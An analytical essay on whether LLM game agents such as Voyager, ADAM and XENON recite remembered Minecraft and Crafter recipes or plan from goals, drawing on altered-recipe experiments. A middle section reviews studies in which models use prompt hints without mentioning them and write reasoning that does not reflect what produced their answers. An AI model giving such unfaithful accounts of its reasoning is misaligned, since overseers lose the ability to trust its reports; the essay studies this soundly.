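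The first two Voyager runs included none of the twelve. The third included a boat and a slab. The slab was made of jungle wood, but the agent never passed through a jungle, so it probably came from a shipwreck or a chest. The curriculum prompt might explain the omissions, since it calls for interesting tasks and better materials. GPT-4 may have passed over a door as neither interesting nor very different from a trapdoor.

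AutoGPT's lists are harder to explain this way, because it played without that prompt. Two of its three runs still made an iron pickaxe, and none made any of the twelve wooden items. GPT-4 wrote the subgoals, which favored items players care about over those that would have raised the count with the least work. This is some of the better evidence that agents recite game knowledge in the ordinary game.

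A planner could have had a reason to do the same, though. An iron pickaxe takes effort to make but gives access to many more items later, and GPT-4 didn't know when the run would end. AutoGPT was also slow, so it may have run out of iterations before the pickaxe could help it collect more.

### Surroundings and amounts

The rest of the lists varied with the landscape. The first run passed through desert, savanna and bamboo jungle and collected cactus, acacia wood and bamboo. The second stayed mostly in snowy country and collected spruce, snowballs and salmon, as well as amethyst, calcite and smooth basalt, which occur together in hollow rocks called geodes. The third crossed twelve kinds of terrain, including an ocean, and collected kelp and made a birch boat. All three lists share thirty items, plus logs and planks of one kind or another, and these include everything needed to make an iron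 pickaxe.

Some of the local items only show that the agent's digging functions picked up whatever was nearby. Others required the agent to choose a recipe. In the first run, it smelted cactus into green dye and combined bamboo with string to make scaffolding. In the second, it combined an amethyst shard with copper ingots to make a spyglass. A fixed checklist would not produce these differences. GPT-4 either fitted its recipe knowledge to the inventory or recalled what people usually make from cactus.

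The amounts look less like planning. Voyager's published skills include programs that smelt five raw iron, catch five fish and mine ten blocks of cobbled deepslate, a dark stone found deep underground. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research*, the developer's notes on reusing Voyager, lists others for five coal ores, five copper ores, five lapis lazuli ores and five cactus blocks. GPT-4 chose five for so many materials that it was probably a habit rather than a calculation, although five iron ores would be exactly enough for a pickaxe and a sword.

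The agents gathered more lapis lazuli than they needed. A single ore yields several pieces, and neither of the two runs that collected lapis made anything from it. After the first piece, more lapis doesn't increase the number of different items collected. But a program can mine five ores almost as easily as one, so a planner might take extra in case it became useful later. The program names don't show whether that is why the agents took more.

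### Four tasks with a set goal

Wang and colleagues also tested whether Voyager could obtain four specific items that are not on the three lists: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. The character started in a new world with an empty inventory and had 50 prompting iterations. GPT-4 first divided each task into subgoals, which replaced the automatic curriculum. The figures are the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts out of three.

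| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 ± 3 (3) | 18 ± 7 (3) | 21 ± 5 (3) | 18 ± 2 (3) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 36 (2) | 30 ± 9 (3) | 27 ± 9 (3) | 26 ± 3 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | none | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT, ReAct, Reflexion | none | none | none | none |

GPT-4 also wrote AutoGPT's subgoals, so AutoGPT's failures probably came more from carrying out plans than from making them.

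The best version of Voyager for comparing open play with play toward a set goal is the one without its skill library, because stored programs can't explain its success. In open play, that version never made a diamond tool in three runs of 160 iterations. With a diamond pickaxe as its goal, it made one in two attempts out of three, after about 36 iterations. The goal made a large difference to what the agent did. It also made compasses and buckets of lava when given those goals, which an agent working through the same list regardless of its goal would not have done.

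This doesn't show that GPT-4 worked out the plans. Players have written instructions for making a compass, so GPT-4 could have recited a different guide for each task. The tasks also have much in common:

| Goal | Logs | Cobblestone | Raw iron | What comes after the third ingot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 | 11 | 3 | iron pickaxe, three diamonds |
| Golden sword | 3 | 11 | 3 | iron pickaxe, two pieces of gold |
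| Compass | 3 | 11 | 7 | iron pickaxe, four more ingots, one redstone |
| Lava bucket | 3 | 11 | 3 | bucket, then a pool of lava |

These amounts exclude fuel and assume the agent wastes nothing. The four tasks are identical up to the third ingot, so gathering similar materials early on is not evidence for either planning or recitation.

The lava bucket task comes closest to separating recited knowledge from reasoning, because its shortest route skips the iron pickaxe. Voyager took about as long on it as on the other three tasks. That could mean it made an unnecessary pickaxe, or only that lava was hard to find. The iteration counts don't show which happened, but the subgoals GPT-4 wrote for the task would.

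Wang and colleagues advise users to rerun flawed lists of subgoals. If they did the same in their own tests, the success rates partly reflect a person's judgement of what a good plan looks like.

### Adding a target to the curriculum

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) compared ordinary Voyager with a "Guided" version, in which they added their benchmark target, such as obtaining diamonds, to the automatic curriculum. They ran each version three times with a newer GPT-4 model, for up to 200 steps. The figures are average steps, with the number of successful runs out of three.

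| First | Ordinary Voyager | Voyager with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 ± 2 (3) | 7 ± 2 (3) |
| Stone tool | 10 ± 3 (3) | 11 ± 2 (3) |
| Iron tool | 27 ± 11 (3) | 24 ± 9 (3) |
| Diamond | 113 ± 41 (2) | 75 ± 20 (2) |

The goal made almost no difference until the agents reached iron, which an agent needs to get a diamond anyway. Ordinary Voyager, whose goal was only variety, reached iron almost as quickly as the version that needed it for a diamond, so it can't have spent many steps on flowers and fish beforehand. Recited game knowledge would explain this, but so would the designers' instruction to upgrade tools, or a plan based on how many items iron makes available.

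The time to diamond fell by a third, as one would expect if the target stopped the agent from getting sidetracked by iron. But each version had only two successful runs. If the averages cover only those runs, as seems likely, the ordinary runs took roughly 84 and 142 steps and the guided ones 61 and 89. (The other common formula for the standard deviation gives 72 and 154, and 55 and 95.) Either way, the faster ordinary run took fewer steps than the slower guided one, and a single lucky find could explain the drop in the average. Each version also failed once, so there is no sign that the target made success more likely.

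Yu and Lu added a goal without removing the old one, and the new goal was at the top of the tool progression. A better test would be a goal that iron doesn't help with, such as collecting wool in all sixteen colours, since the dyes come from flowers, cactus, squid and other sources that don't require iron tools. If the agent had iron tools anyway after about 25 steps, it would be following either its old instructions or a memorized progression.

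Yu and Lu also gave Voyager three goals that depend on a place, with a limit of 100 steps. Voyager found a river in two of three attempts and obtained a log near a river in one. It never had smelted iron while near grass, although it made iron tools in all three of its ordinary runs. Iron usually requires digging and grass is on the surface, so the agent has to get the iron first and then return to the grass. The standard progression doesn't include that return, so an agent that followed it without considering the goal would fail in this way. But an agent that planned from the goal could also fail if it moved around poorly, and their own agent succeeded only once.

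### The reasons GPT-4 writes before each task

The curriculum prompt asks GPT-4 to write some reasoning before it names a task. That reasoning explains why GPT-4 chose iron only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two ways a prompt can lead to an answer. The model can use the prompt to write its reasoning and then use the reasoning to reach an answer, or it can go straight from the prompt to the answer. In the second case, the reasoning may still look sensible and agree with the answer. In Voyager, GPT-4 may choose the next task from the list of completed tasks alone.

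Easy questions seem particularly prone to this. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to predict the answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from the models' internal activity. On questions that mostly test recall, these programs could identify the final answer long before it was apparent from the written reasoning. Using them to cut the reasoning short removed up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On difficult questions that took several steps, it removed at most 30%, and Boppana and colleagues describe the reasoning there as genuine. Going from a wooden to a stone pickaxe is much more like the recall questions. Adding up the seven ingots for a compass and the pickaxe needed to make it takes several steps, so GPT-4's reasons might be more reliable there.

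Written reasoning can control what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small Qwen models on tasks with log files, some of which were locked. In some cases, a file's lock had changed since the model first read about it. Without written reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model moved the file that was now locked in 17 cases and the unlocked one in 4. After reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked one in 37. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with different text, its actions mostly followed the replacement. This fits earlier work, reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

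According to the same review, when researchers put a hint in a prompt, models often used it to answer without mentioning it in their reasoning. Voyager's prompt includes strong hints, such as the instruction to upgrade tools with better materials, so GPT-4 could follow that instruction and give a different reason for its choice.

An agent can also make a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had language models play poker and write down their estimates, the rule they were using and their decision. The models carried out the decision they had written in over 98% of cases, but that decision often didn't follow from the rule. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it had a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7%, restated a rule that meant it should raise, and then only called. It made 218 such errors, and all but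 about one were on the cautious side. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically halved the error rate.

The task that GPT-4 names in Voyager is therefore probably a good guide to what the agent will attempt, but the reason it gives is a weaker guide to why it chose that task. A model's steady preference can also outweigh a rule it has just written down, as caution did in the poker games, and a preference for the usual tool order could outweigh Voyager's stated goal in the same way. These studies used newer models, though, some of them specially trained to reason at length. GPT-4 in 2023 wrote only a few words before each task, which left it less room to reason.

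A swap like the one in *Computation, Not Memory* would be easy to run on Voyager. An experimenter could replace GPT-4's written reason for wanting cobblestone with one about food and let the model continue. If it still proposed cobblestone, the reason had little to do with the choice. If it proposed hunting instead, the written reasons at least influence what the agent gathers.

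## Experiments in Minecraft with altered recipes

Changing Minecraft's recipes tests more directly whether GPT-4's next task came from memory. Swapping its written reasons for other text could show only whether those reasons influence the task. In the ordinary game, GPT-4's memory of the iron pickaxe matches the real recipe, so an agent that relies on memory and one that learns recipes by playing both collect three iron ingots. If an experimenter changes the recipe to require three copper ingots but keeps the agent's goal, instructions and digging skill the same, an agent that relies only on memory will keep collecting iron.

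Any agent will be slower after a recipe is changed, however well it reasons, because it has to find the new one. With ten kinds of material in its inventory, there are 45 ways to choose two of them and 120 ways to choose three, ignoring amounts. A drop in speed alone is therefore weak evidence that the agent was reciting. Its behavior after a failed attempt is more informative, since a reciting agent goes back for the old ingredients and a reasoning one tries something else. The experimenter also has to control the game's error messages, which can end the search early by naming the missing ingredients.

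Yu and Lu altered recipes to test ADAM, an agent that learns the dependency graph by experiment. Lee and colleagues also altered recipes to test XENON, which starts from a language model's remembered graph and corrects it.

### How ADAM learns what an action requires

ADAM can perform 41 actions, such as gathering logs or crafting planks, but the software hides their names. The language model sees only a letter for each action, so it can't tell from the name that a certain action makes a crafting table. ADAM learns about each action as follows:

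1. The software starts a copy of the game in which the character already carries every kind of item that ADAM has encountered. It performs the action and records which items the character used up and which it gained. It does this several times, because digging often yields extra items such as andesite.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the main experiments, reads these records and guesses which items the action requires and which it produces.
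3. The software gives a character only the items in the guess and tries the action. If it works, the software removes one item at a time and tries again. An item stays in the graph only if the action never succeeds without it.

Suppose the model guesses that making planks requires logs and a crafting table. The character can't make planks without logs but can make them without the table, so ADAM keeps the arrow from logs to planks and deletes the one from the table. This check removes items the model added by mistake but can't supply one the model left out. If the guessed items aren't enough, the model has to guess again, and after repeated failures the software collects new records.

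When the graph covers everything a task requires, ADAM starts the task with an empty inventory. The language model reads the graph and the inventory, breaks the task into steps and chooses actions. In the ordinary game, ADAM's graph differed from the correct one by about 2 arrows, compared with 32 for an empty graph. ADAM obtained diamonds in all three runs.

Yu and Lu describe this as learning from scratch, which overstates it a little. The model still sees the items' real names, and a sample answer in its prompt includes the fact that collecting redstone takes an iron pickaxe. The software also makes actions available in stages, so ADAM can't try mining until it has a mining tool. Lee and colleagues call this a curriculum written by experts. They also object that ADAM's characters start their experiments with supplies, including 32 of each crafting material. ADAM's progress from wood to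 iron therefore depends a lot on its designers' choices and is not good evidence that a language model would choose the same order.

### Voyager with altered recipes

Yu and Lu altered the game by changing what some items on the way to a diamond require. They show the changes as added and removed arrows in a drawing of the tech tree and don't list them in the text. They compared ADAM with two versions of Voyager, the ordinary one and the one with the target in its curriculum, and with versions of ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT adapted to act through ADAM's software. Each agent had three runs of up to 200 steps. The table gives the average number of steps to the first tool and the number of successful runs out of three.

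| Agent | Wooden tool, ordinary game | Wooden tool, altered game | Stone tool, ordinary game | Stone tool, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 8 (3) | 95 (2) | 10 (3) | 152 (2) |
| Voyager with the target | 7 (3) | 108 (2) | 11 (3) | 176 (1) |
| ReAct | 51 (2) | 91 (2) | 96 (1) | 139 (1) |
| Reflexion | 60 (3) | 76 (2) | 122 (2) | 120 (2) |
| AutoGPT | 49 (2) | 82 (2) | 103 (2) | 124 (1) |
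| ADAM | 23 (3) | 28 (3) | 33 (3) | 52 (3) |

In the altered game, only ADAM made iron tools. It did so in all three runs, after 94 steps on average, and found diamonds in two of them. None of the other agents got further than raw iron.

ADAM's results give a rough idea of how much harder the altered game was. ADAM took 1.2 times as long as in the ordinary game to make a wooden tool and 1.8 times as long to make an iron one. Voyager took twelve times as long to make a wooden tool, so the harder route explains only a little of its slowdown. Voyager made its first wooden tool at least six times as fast as ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT in the ordinary game, but was no faster than they were with altered recipes.

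Voyager lost its lead when the recipes were altered, which is good evidence that its early speed came from recipes GPT-4 remembered. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 recited the order of tools, because an agent that worked out its plans from remembered recipes would also have lost its lead.

The experiment has a serious flaw, however. Voyager's crafting function tells GPT-4 which ingredients are missing, and Yu and Lu kept these messages in the altered game, although they note that the feedback "may not align with the changes". GPT-4 may therefore have received false information. If GPT-4 is told that it needs two more sticks, fetching sticks is reasonable whether or not it remembers the old recipe. Voyager's slowdown could come from relying on remembered recipes or from trusting incorrect messages. Correct messages would have made the test fairer, though perhaps too easy.

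Voyager eventually made stone tools in two of its three runs. The long delay before its first wooden tool suggests that the changes affected even the earliest recipes. If so, an agent that could only repeat the old recipes would not have made any tools, so either GPT-4 tried something else or the character happened to be carrying what the new recipe required.

ADAM also had an advantage unrelated to memory. Its character carried supplies while it was learning, so it lost little when an attempt failed, whereas Voyager had to gather the ingredients for each attempt. This probably explains some of ADAM's lead over Voyager.

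### Learning new recipes from records

GPT-4 learned new recipes when it had good evidence, despite what it remembered. Yu and Lu tested the guessing step separately by giving several language models records from both versions of the game. They counted the wrong or unnecessary items in each guess, and how many of 35 cases ADAM solved after checking the guesses.

| Model | Wrong or unnecessary items, ordinary game | Wrong or unnecessary items, altered game | Cases solved, ordinary game | Cases solved, altered game |
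|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 | 0.1 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2 | 0.3 | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on recipes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on recipes | 1.8 | no figure | 5 | 0 |

In the altered game, GPT-4 used the records rather than giving the old recipes, as it would have if it had simply been reciting them. This suggests that Voyager's difficulties came at least partly from the information GPT-4 received.

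Yu and Lu fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on 754 questions about Minecraft's recipes. In the ordinary game, this raised the number of cases the 70-billion-parameter model solved from 23 to 27. It didn't help in the altered game, where the fine-tuned model solved 15 cases and the original solved 16. The smaller model had learned the same recipes but was poor at drawing conclusions from the records, and it solved none of the altered cases.

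Reading the records is much easier than discovering a recipe, though. When the character makes planks, the records show that it lost a log and gained planks, so the model has little to infer. Tools and crafting tables are harder because an action can require them without using them up. The character is carrying everything, so the model has to judge which items mattered. ADAM's checks then remove any extra items from the guess. The software also decides which experiments to run, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would have thought of running them.

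### How XENON corrects a remembered graph

XENON uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small model that gave exactly the right ingredients and amounts for only 8% of items. After each step, XENON learns only whether the step succeeded or failed, without a reason. It corrects its graph as follows:

1. Lee and colleagues supply three human-written plans, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond. Qwen predicts the requirements of all the other items, and XENON turns these predictions into its first graph.
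2. XENON chooses an item to pursue. It looks for one that it has never obtained but whose supposed ingredients it has, favouring items with few corrections so far and few prerequisites.
3. An ordinary algorithm works back from that item through the graph and adds up the amounts. Qwen decides only whether to mine, craft or smelt each item.
4. XENON counts how often each action succeeds and fails for each item. When an action has at least two more failures than successes, XENON stops offering it to Qwen as an option.
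5. If all three actions have failed in this way, XENON concludes that the ingredients in its graph are wrong. It discards them and borrows the ingredients of the three most similar items that it has already obtained. It judges similarity by the items' names.
6. When XENON finally obtains the item, it records what the character actually used and replaces the guess.

Players make iron nuggets from an iron ingot, for example, but Qwen gave iron ore as the ingredient. The items most similar to the nugget include the iron pickaxe and the iron shovel, which both require iron ingots. XENON would therefore have the character bring ingots, along with sticks and whatever else the similar items require. The extra items do no harm, because crafting in these experiments works whenever the character has the right ingredients.

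If more than three corrections fail, XENON treats the item as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the recipes of other items. In case the item is real, XENON also tries carrying eight of every material it has ever used in crafting.

The agent carries extra materials because it doesn't know which ones it needs. Stockpiling helps with nearly any goal here, and it helps more the less the agent knows about the recipes. But Lee and colleagues wrote this strategy into the software, so it isn't evidence that a language model would think of it. They also found that doubling the amounts XENON collected for a guess lowered its accuracy in a version of the game with less reliable controls.

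### When the language model corrects itself

Lee and colleagues ran their altered-rules test in MC-TextWorld, which reproduces Minecraft's rules as text, without a landscape. Mining succeeds immediately if the character has the right tool, so getting lost or falling into lava can't cause a failure. For some items, they replaced one required item with another drawn at random from a list. In a separate condition, they changed the action, so the agent had to mine or smelt something that players normally craft.

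The strongest version of the test changed seven items. Each score below is the share of the 67 items whose requirements the agent had exactly right after 3,000 steps, averaged over 15 runs. All three versions of the agent had XENON's memory of failed actions.

| How the agent corrected its beliefs about ingredients | Ordinary rules | Altered ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| XENON's borrowing from similar items | 0.97 | 0.97 |
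| Qwen revised its own beliefs | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| No correction | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Without correction, the agent went from about 36 correct items to 9, although only seven recipes had changed. A wrong belief about one important tool blocks every item that depends on that tool, so an agent that never learns the new recipe for a stone pickaxe can't get iron or anything made from iron. The drop in the score therefore exaggerates how many wrong beliefs the model held.

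Lee and colleagues conclude that a language model's self-correction is ineffective when the facts conflict with its training. That is fair compared with XENON's score of 0.97, but Qwen's corrections still helped under altered ingredients, leaving the agent with about 20 correct items instead of 9.

Qwen's corrections of its own actions did not help when the required actions were altered. When Qwen corrected the actions and XENON's method corrected the ingredients, the agent scored 0.93 under ordinary rules and 0.12 under altered actions. It also scored 0.12 under altered actions with no correction of actions. The altered actions conflict with ordinary language as well as Minecraft guides, because the word "pickaxe" suggests something people craft, not something they dig out of the ground. A model could therefore fail this condition without knowing anything about the game.

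When Qwen tried to correct a failed plan for getting an iron nugget, the prompt showed it that plan, the character's inventory and the true recipes of three similar items. Qwen gave the same wrong ingredients again. That wasn't unreasonable in itself, because the plan had been to mine the nugget, so the action might have been at fault. But Qwen chose mining again and blamed the failure on a lack of iron ore, although the inventory in the prompt listed two pieces.

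Qwen did better in another experiment, in which Lee and colleagues changed the rules halfway through the run and told the agent which items they had changed, but not how. The agent in which Qwen corrected itself relearned 80% of the altered ingredients, compared with 49% for an adapted version of DECKARD that didn't correct its predictions. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in recognising that a remembered fact is wrong. Self-correction again failed completely when the actions changed.

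The model also corrected itself fairly well in a simple cooking game, where it had to find the right tool and command for each step of a recipe. It succeeded in 75% of episodes, compared with 9% for the version without correction and 100% for XENON. It had only six tools to choose from, so there were few wrong answers to try.

All of these results come from small models with very little feedback. Qwen received no explanation when a step failed, whereas GPT-4 in Voyager receives error messages. Lee and colleagues also tried Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and the self-correcting agent did noticeably worse with it. They take this as a sign that the correction method matters more than model size. The result also suggests that self-correction improves with size, but their tests stop at 7 billion parameters.

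Similar problems appear outside Minecraft. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested language models on multi-step questions that contradicted some of what the models had learned. The models often ignored the new information and relied on stored knowledge. Simple further training had limited success in teaching them to answer such questions and often damaged what they already knew.

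### Correct beliefs and bad plans

An agent can fail in an altered game because it still believes the old recipe, or because it has learned the new recipe but doesn't use it when planning. XENON's scores measure only the agent's beliefs, because its software plans back from the goal and a correct dependency graph therefore gives a nearly correct plan.

Lee and colleagues saw the other kind of failure when they gave an agent called Optimus-1 the correct graph for the ordinary game. Qwen received a list of every item the task required, with amounts, and wrote the whole plan at once. In 44% of the failed runs, the plan left out something on the list, and in 37% it contained an action that didn't work for the item. The agent completed 34% of its tasks. XENON used the same model and graph but asked Qwen about one item at a time, and it completed 79%.

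A researcher who saw only the outcomes could not distinguish Qwen's omissions from reliance on old recipes, because the agent ends up without the item either way. A comprehension check like those Wu and colleagues used would distinguish the two, but Yu and Lu report none for Voyager. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4 was still relying on the old recipes after dozens of failures, or had learned the new ones and planned badly.

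ADAM provides better evidence that GPT-4 Turbo could plan under altered rules. The model was given the character's inventory and a graph of the rules that contradicted its training, and it had to break the task into steps. Its plans led the agent to iron tools in every run and to diamonds in two of three. These results fit an agent that works out its plans from supplied rules, since a model that could only recite the usual order would have sent the character for the wrong ingredients. However, the route has only about a dozen items, so following the graph takes only modest planning.

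### Newer models and unaltered rules

The altered-recipe results come from old or small models. ADAM used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024, and XENON's main model has 7 billion parameters. No one seems to have published an altered-recipe experiment in Minecraft with a leading 2026 model, so the conclusion that language models keep using remembered recipes may not hold for current models.

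The recent run in which four Gemini 4 agents beat Minecraft doesn't settle whether such agents recite game knowledge or reason from a goal, because they played with the ordinary rules. They received a one-paragraph objective and no strategy, and they killed the dragon after 27 hours and 2,783 programs. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* acknowledges that the model knows a great deal about Minecraft from training, and that the run doesn't test whether it could play a game it had never seen.

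The run suggests that the agents didn't use this knowledge as a checklist. Healing crystals restore the dragon's health, so players usually destroy them first. The agents lit the portal to the dragon's region after about 13 hours, but none of them pointed out that the crystals were keeping the dragon at full health until about 21 hours into the run. An agent reciting a guide would have destroyed the crystals first. Either the model didn't recall this fact when it was useful, or the agents knew it and took hours to act on it.

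In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to light lamps in a given pattern by building circuits from redstone, a material that carries power. The researchers chose tasks that depend on details a model is unlikely to remember accurately, such as the fact that a signal weakens by one unit per block and disappears after 15. The best models succeeded in only about 26% of attempts.

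Gemini 3 Pro's success rate doubled to 52.5% when Zhou and colleagues gave it hints about what it needed to find out, without the answers. It rose to 64% when a second agent ran controlled experiments for it. Qwen also did much better after learning which of its beliefs were out of date. Even the much stronger models of late 2025 apparently had trouble noticing gaps in their own knowledge. The redstone test used the game's standard rules, but Zhou and colleagues point out that programmers could change them to stop agents from relying on memorized solutions.

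*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed what an agent's tools can detect rather than the recipes, but its setup is a good example for altered-recipe experiments. In Voyager and ADAM, the mining function can find ore behind solid rock, so the agent doesn't really have to search for it. Three mid-sized models from 2026 reached diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with access to hidden ore, but in 32% to 40% when the tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched.

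Yi and colleagues changed only this setting and kept the agent, tools and worlds the same. They used ten worlds and ran each model five times per world in each condition, compared with three runs per agent in the ADAM experiment. The same procedure would work for comparing standard and altered recipes. Their results also help to interpret the ADAM experiment. Voyager's tools already searched for materials, so difficulty in finding them is unlikely to explain why it slowed down so much.

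Another way to avoid remembered recipes is to invent a game. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can discover rules from feedback and apply them in later attempts. One of its games, GemForge, requires players to discover recipes that build on one another and manage scarce ingredients. The models' training text would contain no guide to such a game, so success would show that an agent can learn a dependency graph by playing. It would not show whether the agent can give up a recipe it already believes, because the agent starts with no recipes for GemForge. Testing that requires familiar items whose rules have changed, as in Mars, a benchmark that alters the rules of Crafter.

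## Experiments in Crafter with altered rules

Crafter is a small survival game that Danijar Hafner released in 2021. It resembles a flat, simplified Minecraft. Each game has a new map of grass, lakes and mountains, with cows, zombies and skeletons. The map is 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees only the nearest 63 squares. At every step the player picks one of 17 actions while keeping up the character's health, food, water and energy. The player can unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, eating a plant, killing a zombie and making an iron sword.

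Crafter's tech tree is a short version of Minecraft's. A player can collect wood with bare hands but needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and coal, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamond. A table takes two pieces of wood, and a furnace takes four of stone. Every pickaxe takes one piece of wood. The stone pickaxe also takes one stone, and the iron pickaxe also takes one coal and one iron. In total, getting a diamond takes five pieces of wood, five of stone, one of coal and one of iron. Someone who knows Minecraft could guess most of this. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's world, and it answered 81% correctly.

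### How Mars changes the game

Mars generates versions of Crafter with different rules. Tang and colleagues change three kinds of rule:

- **Terrain:** where materials lie and what happens to a character who walks on them. Iron may lie beside sand, and lava may be safe.
- **Survival:** which creatures attack, and what eating or drinking does. Cows may shoot arrows.
- **Task dependencies:** what each block yields, which tool it takes, and which materials make a table or a furnace.

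The altered rules do not change the raw materials of the tools, because a tool's name usually gives its material. An agent therefore never has to make a stone pickaxe without stone. Other changes still clash with ordinary language; for example, a block of stone may yield diamonds.

Software checks that each new world is playable. It searches the altered dependency graph for deadlocks, such as a world where collecting wood requires a wooden pickaxe and making a wooden pickaxe requires wood. It also simulates unlocking every achievement to make sure the map has enough materials. Tang and colleagues then had skilled Crafter players try the seven worlds they had chosen for their experiments. After five games, the players earned rewards of 16 to 18, at one point per achievement, which suggests that people who know the old rules can learn new ones quickly.

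In one of the seven worlds, only the dependencies change:

| To obtain | Ordinary Crafter | World with changed dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | tree, by hand | grass, by hand |
| Stone | stone block, wooden pickaxe | tree, iron pickaxe |
| Coal | coal block, wooden pickaxe | diamond block, by hand |
| Iron | iron block, stone pickaxe | coal block, wooden pickaxe |
| Diamond | diamond block, iron pickaxe | stone block, by hand |
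| Table | 2 wood | 2 diamonds |
| Furnace | 4 stone | 4 iron |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 stone, near a table | the same, near a table and a furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron, near a table and a furnace | the same, near a table |

These rules reverse part of the usual order of progression. Players need diamonds first instead of last, because the table requires two of them. They have to make the iron pickaxe before the stone one, because stone comes only from trees and can be collected only with an iron pickaxe. An agent that follows the memorized order of wood, stone, iron, diamond would get stuck almost immediately, while a planner that knew the new rules would have no more trouble than in the ordinary game.

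### The agents and their results

All the language-model agents used a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which received a text description of the screen. Tang and colleagues warned the agents in the prompts that some mechanics differ from Minecraft's, so the agents had a reason not to rely on recalled game knowledge.

The simplest agent was ReAct, which kept only a short record of recent steps. A second agent, Skill Library, was a simplified version of Voyager and of JARVIS-1, another Minecraft agent. GPT-4 proposed a task, split it into subgoals and chose the actions, and the software stored successful plans for reuse. The prompt for proposing tasks borrowed Voyager's goal of discovering diverse things and becoming the best player, but the tasks came from a fixed list of the 22 achievements. Mars therefore tests how agents reach goals their designers chose, and its results are little evidence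 of what the agents would gather if they could choose.

Tang and colleagues' own agent, Induction from Reflection, adds a step to Skill Library. After each subgoal, GPT-4 writes down rules that might explain what happened, and the agent can use them later. They also trained DreamerV3 from scratch in each world for a million steps. Since DreamerV3 starts with no knowledge of either game, its results give a rough idea of how hard each world is in itself.

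The table gives average rewards over nine runs for the language-model agents and twenty for DreamerV3. An agent earns points for achievements and also gains or loses a tenth of a point whenever its health rises or falls by one.

| Rules changed | ReAct | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
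| Survival | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Dependencies | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain, survival | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain, dependencies | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival, dependencies | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

Changing the terrain did not hurt the Skill Library agent. Its reward rose from 8.0 to 9.5, which is within the normal variation between runs. Changing the dependencies cut its reward from 8.0 to 1.5, a fall of 81%. In the same world, ReAct lost 35% and DreamerV3, which had nothing to unlearn, lost 23%. The new dependencies therefore made the world somewhat harder in itself, but not nearly enough to explain Skill Library's loss.

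Two of the mixed worlds complicate this picture. Skill Library fell to 3.0 when terrain and survival rules changed together, even though the dependencies stayed the same, so agents can evidently fail in Mars for reasons unrelated to recipes, such as dying early. Skill Library also did slightly better than ReAct when terrain and dependencies both changed. The pickaxes in that world still come in the usual order of wood, stone and iron, which may be why remembered plans did less harm there. Tang and colleagues tested only one world of each type, so a single unlucky rule could account for much of the result for any one type.

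Agents that aren't language models can be rigid in the same way. When Tang and colleagues moved a DreamerV3 agent trained only in ordinary Crafter to the world with changed dependencies, its reward dropped from 11.5 to 3.0. It had learned one set of rules and couldn't revise them on the spot.

### How stored successes mislead

Skill Library keeps only plans that worked, but a plan can succeed for a reason its text doesn't mention. In the world with changed dependencies, digging grass yields wood and chopping a tree by hand yields nothing. The library nevertheless contained a plan for collecting wood by walking right, finding a tree and mining it. Tang and colleagues infer that GPT-4 accidentally dug some grass while carrying out the plan and received wood. The software then recorded the task as a success and stored the plan as written, so the agent retrieved it in later attempts and went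 looking for trees again.

A store of successes also leaves out the most useful facts in an altered world, namely which actions fail. XENON addresses this by counting failed actions. Voyager is less likely than Skill Library to misrecord what worked, because it stores programs it has run, and a program records what the character did more closely than a plan in words does. But Voyager's critic relies mostly on the inventory, so a program that picks up the right item by accident could still enter the library under the wrong description.

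The Skill Library agent collected diamonds more often in the world with changed dependencies than in the ordinary game. In the changed world, digging at stone with bare hands yields a diamond, so the agent didn't need to make a series of tools first and could get diamonds by accident while trying to get stone. It placed tables less often, although a table takes only two diamonds, so it had the right material but wasn't using it for the next step. Someone who counted only diamonds would have concluded that the agent had become better at pursuing them.

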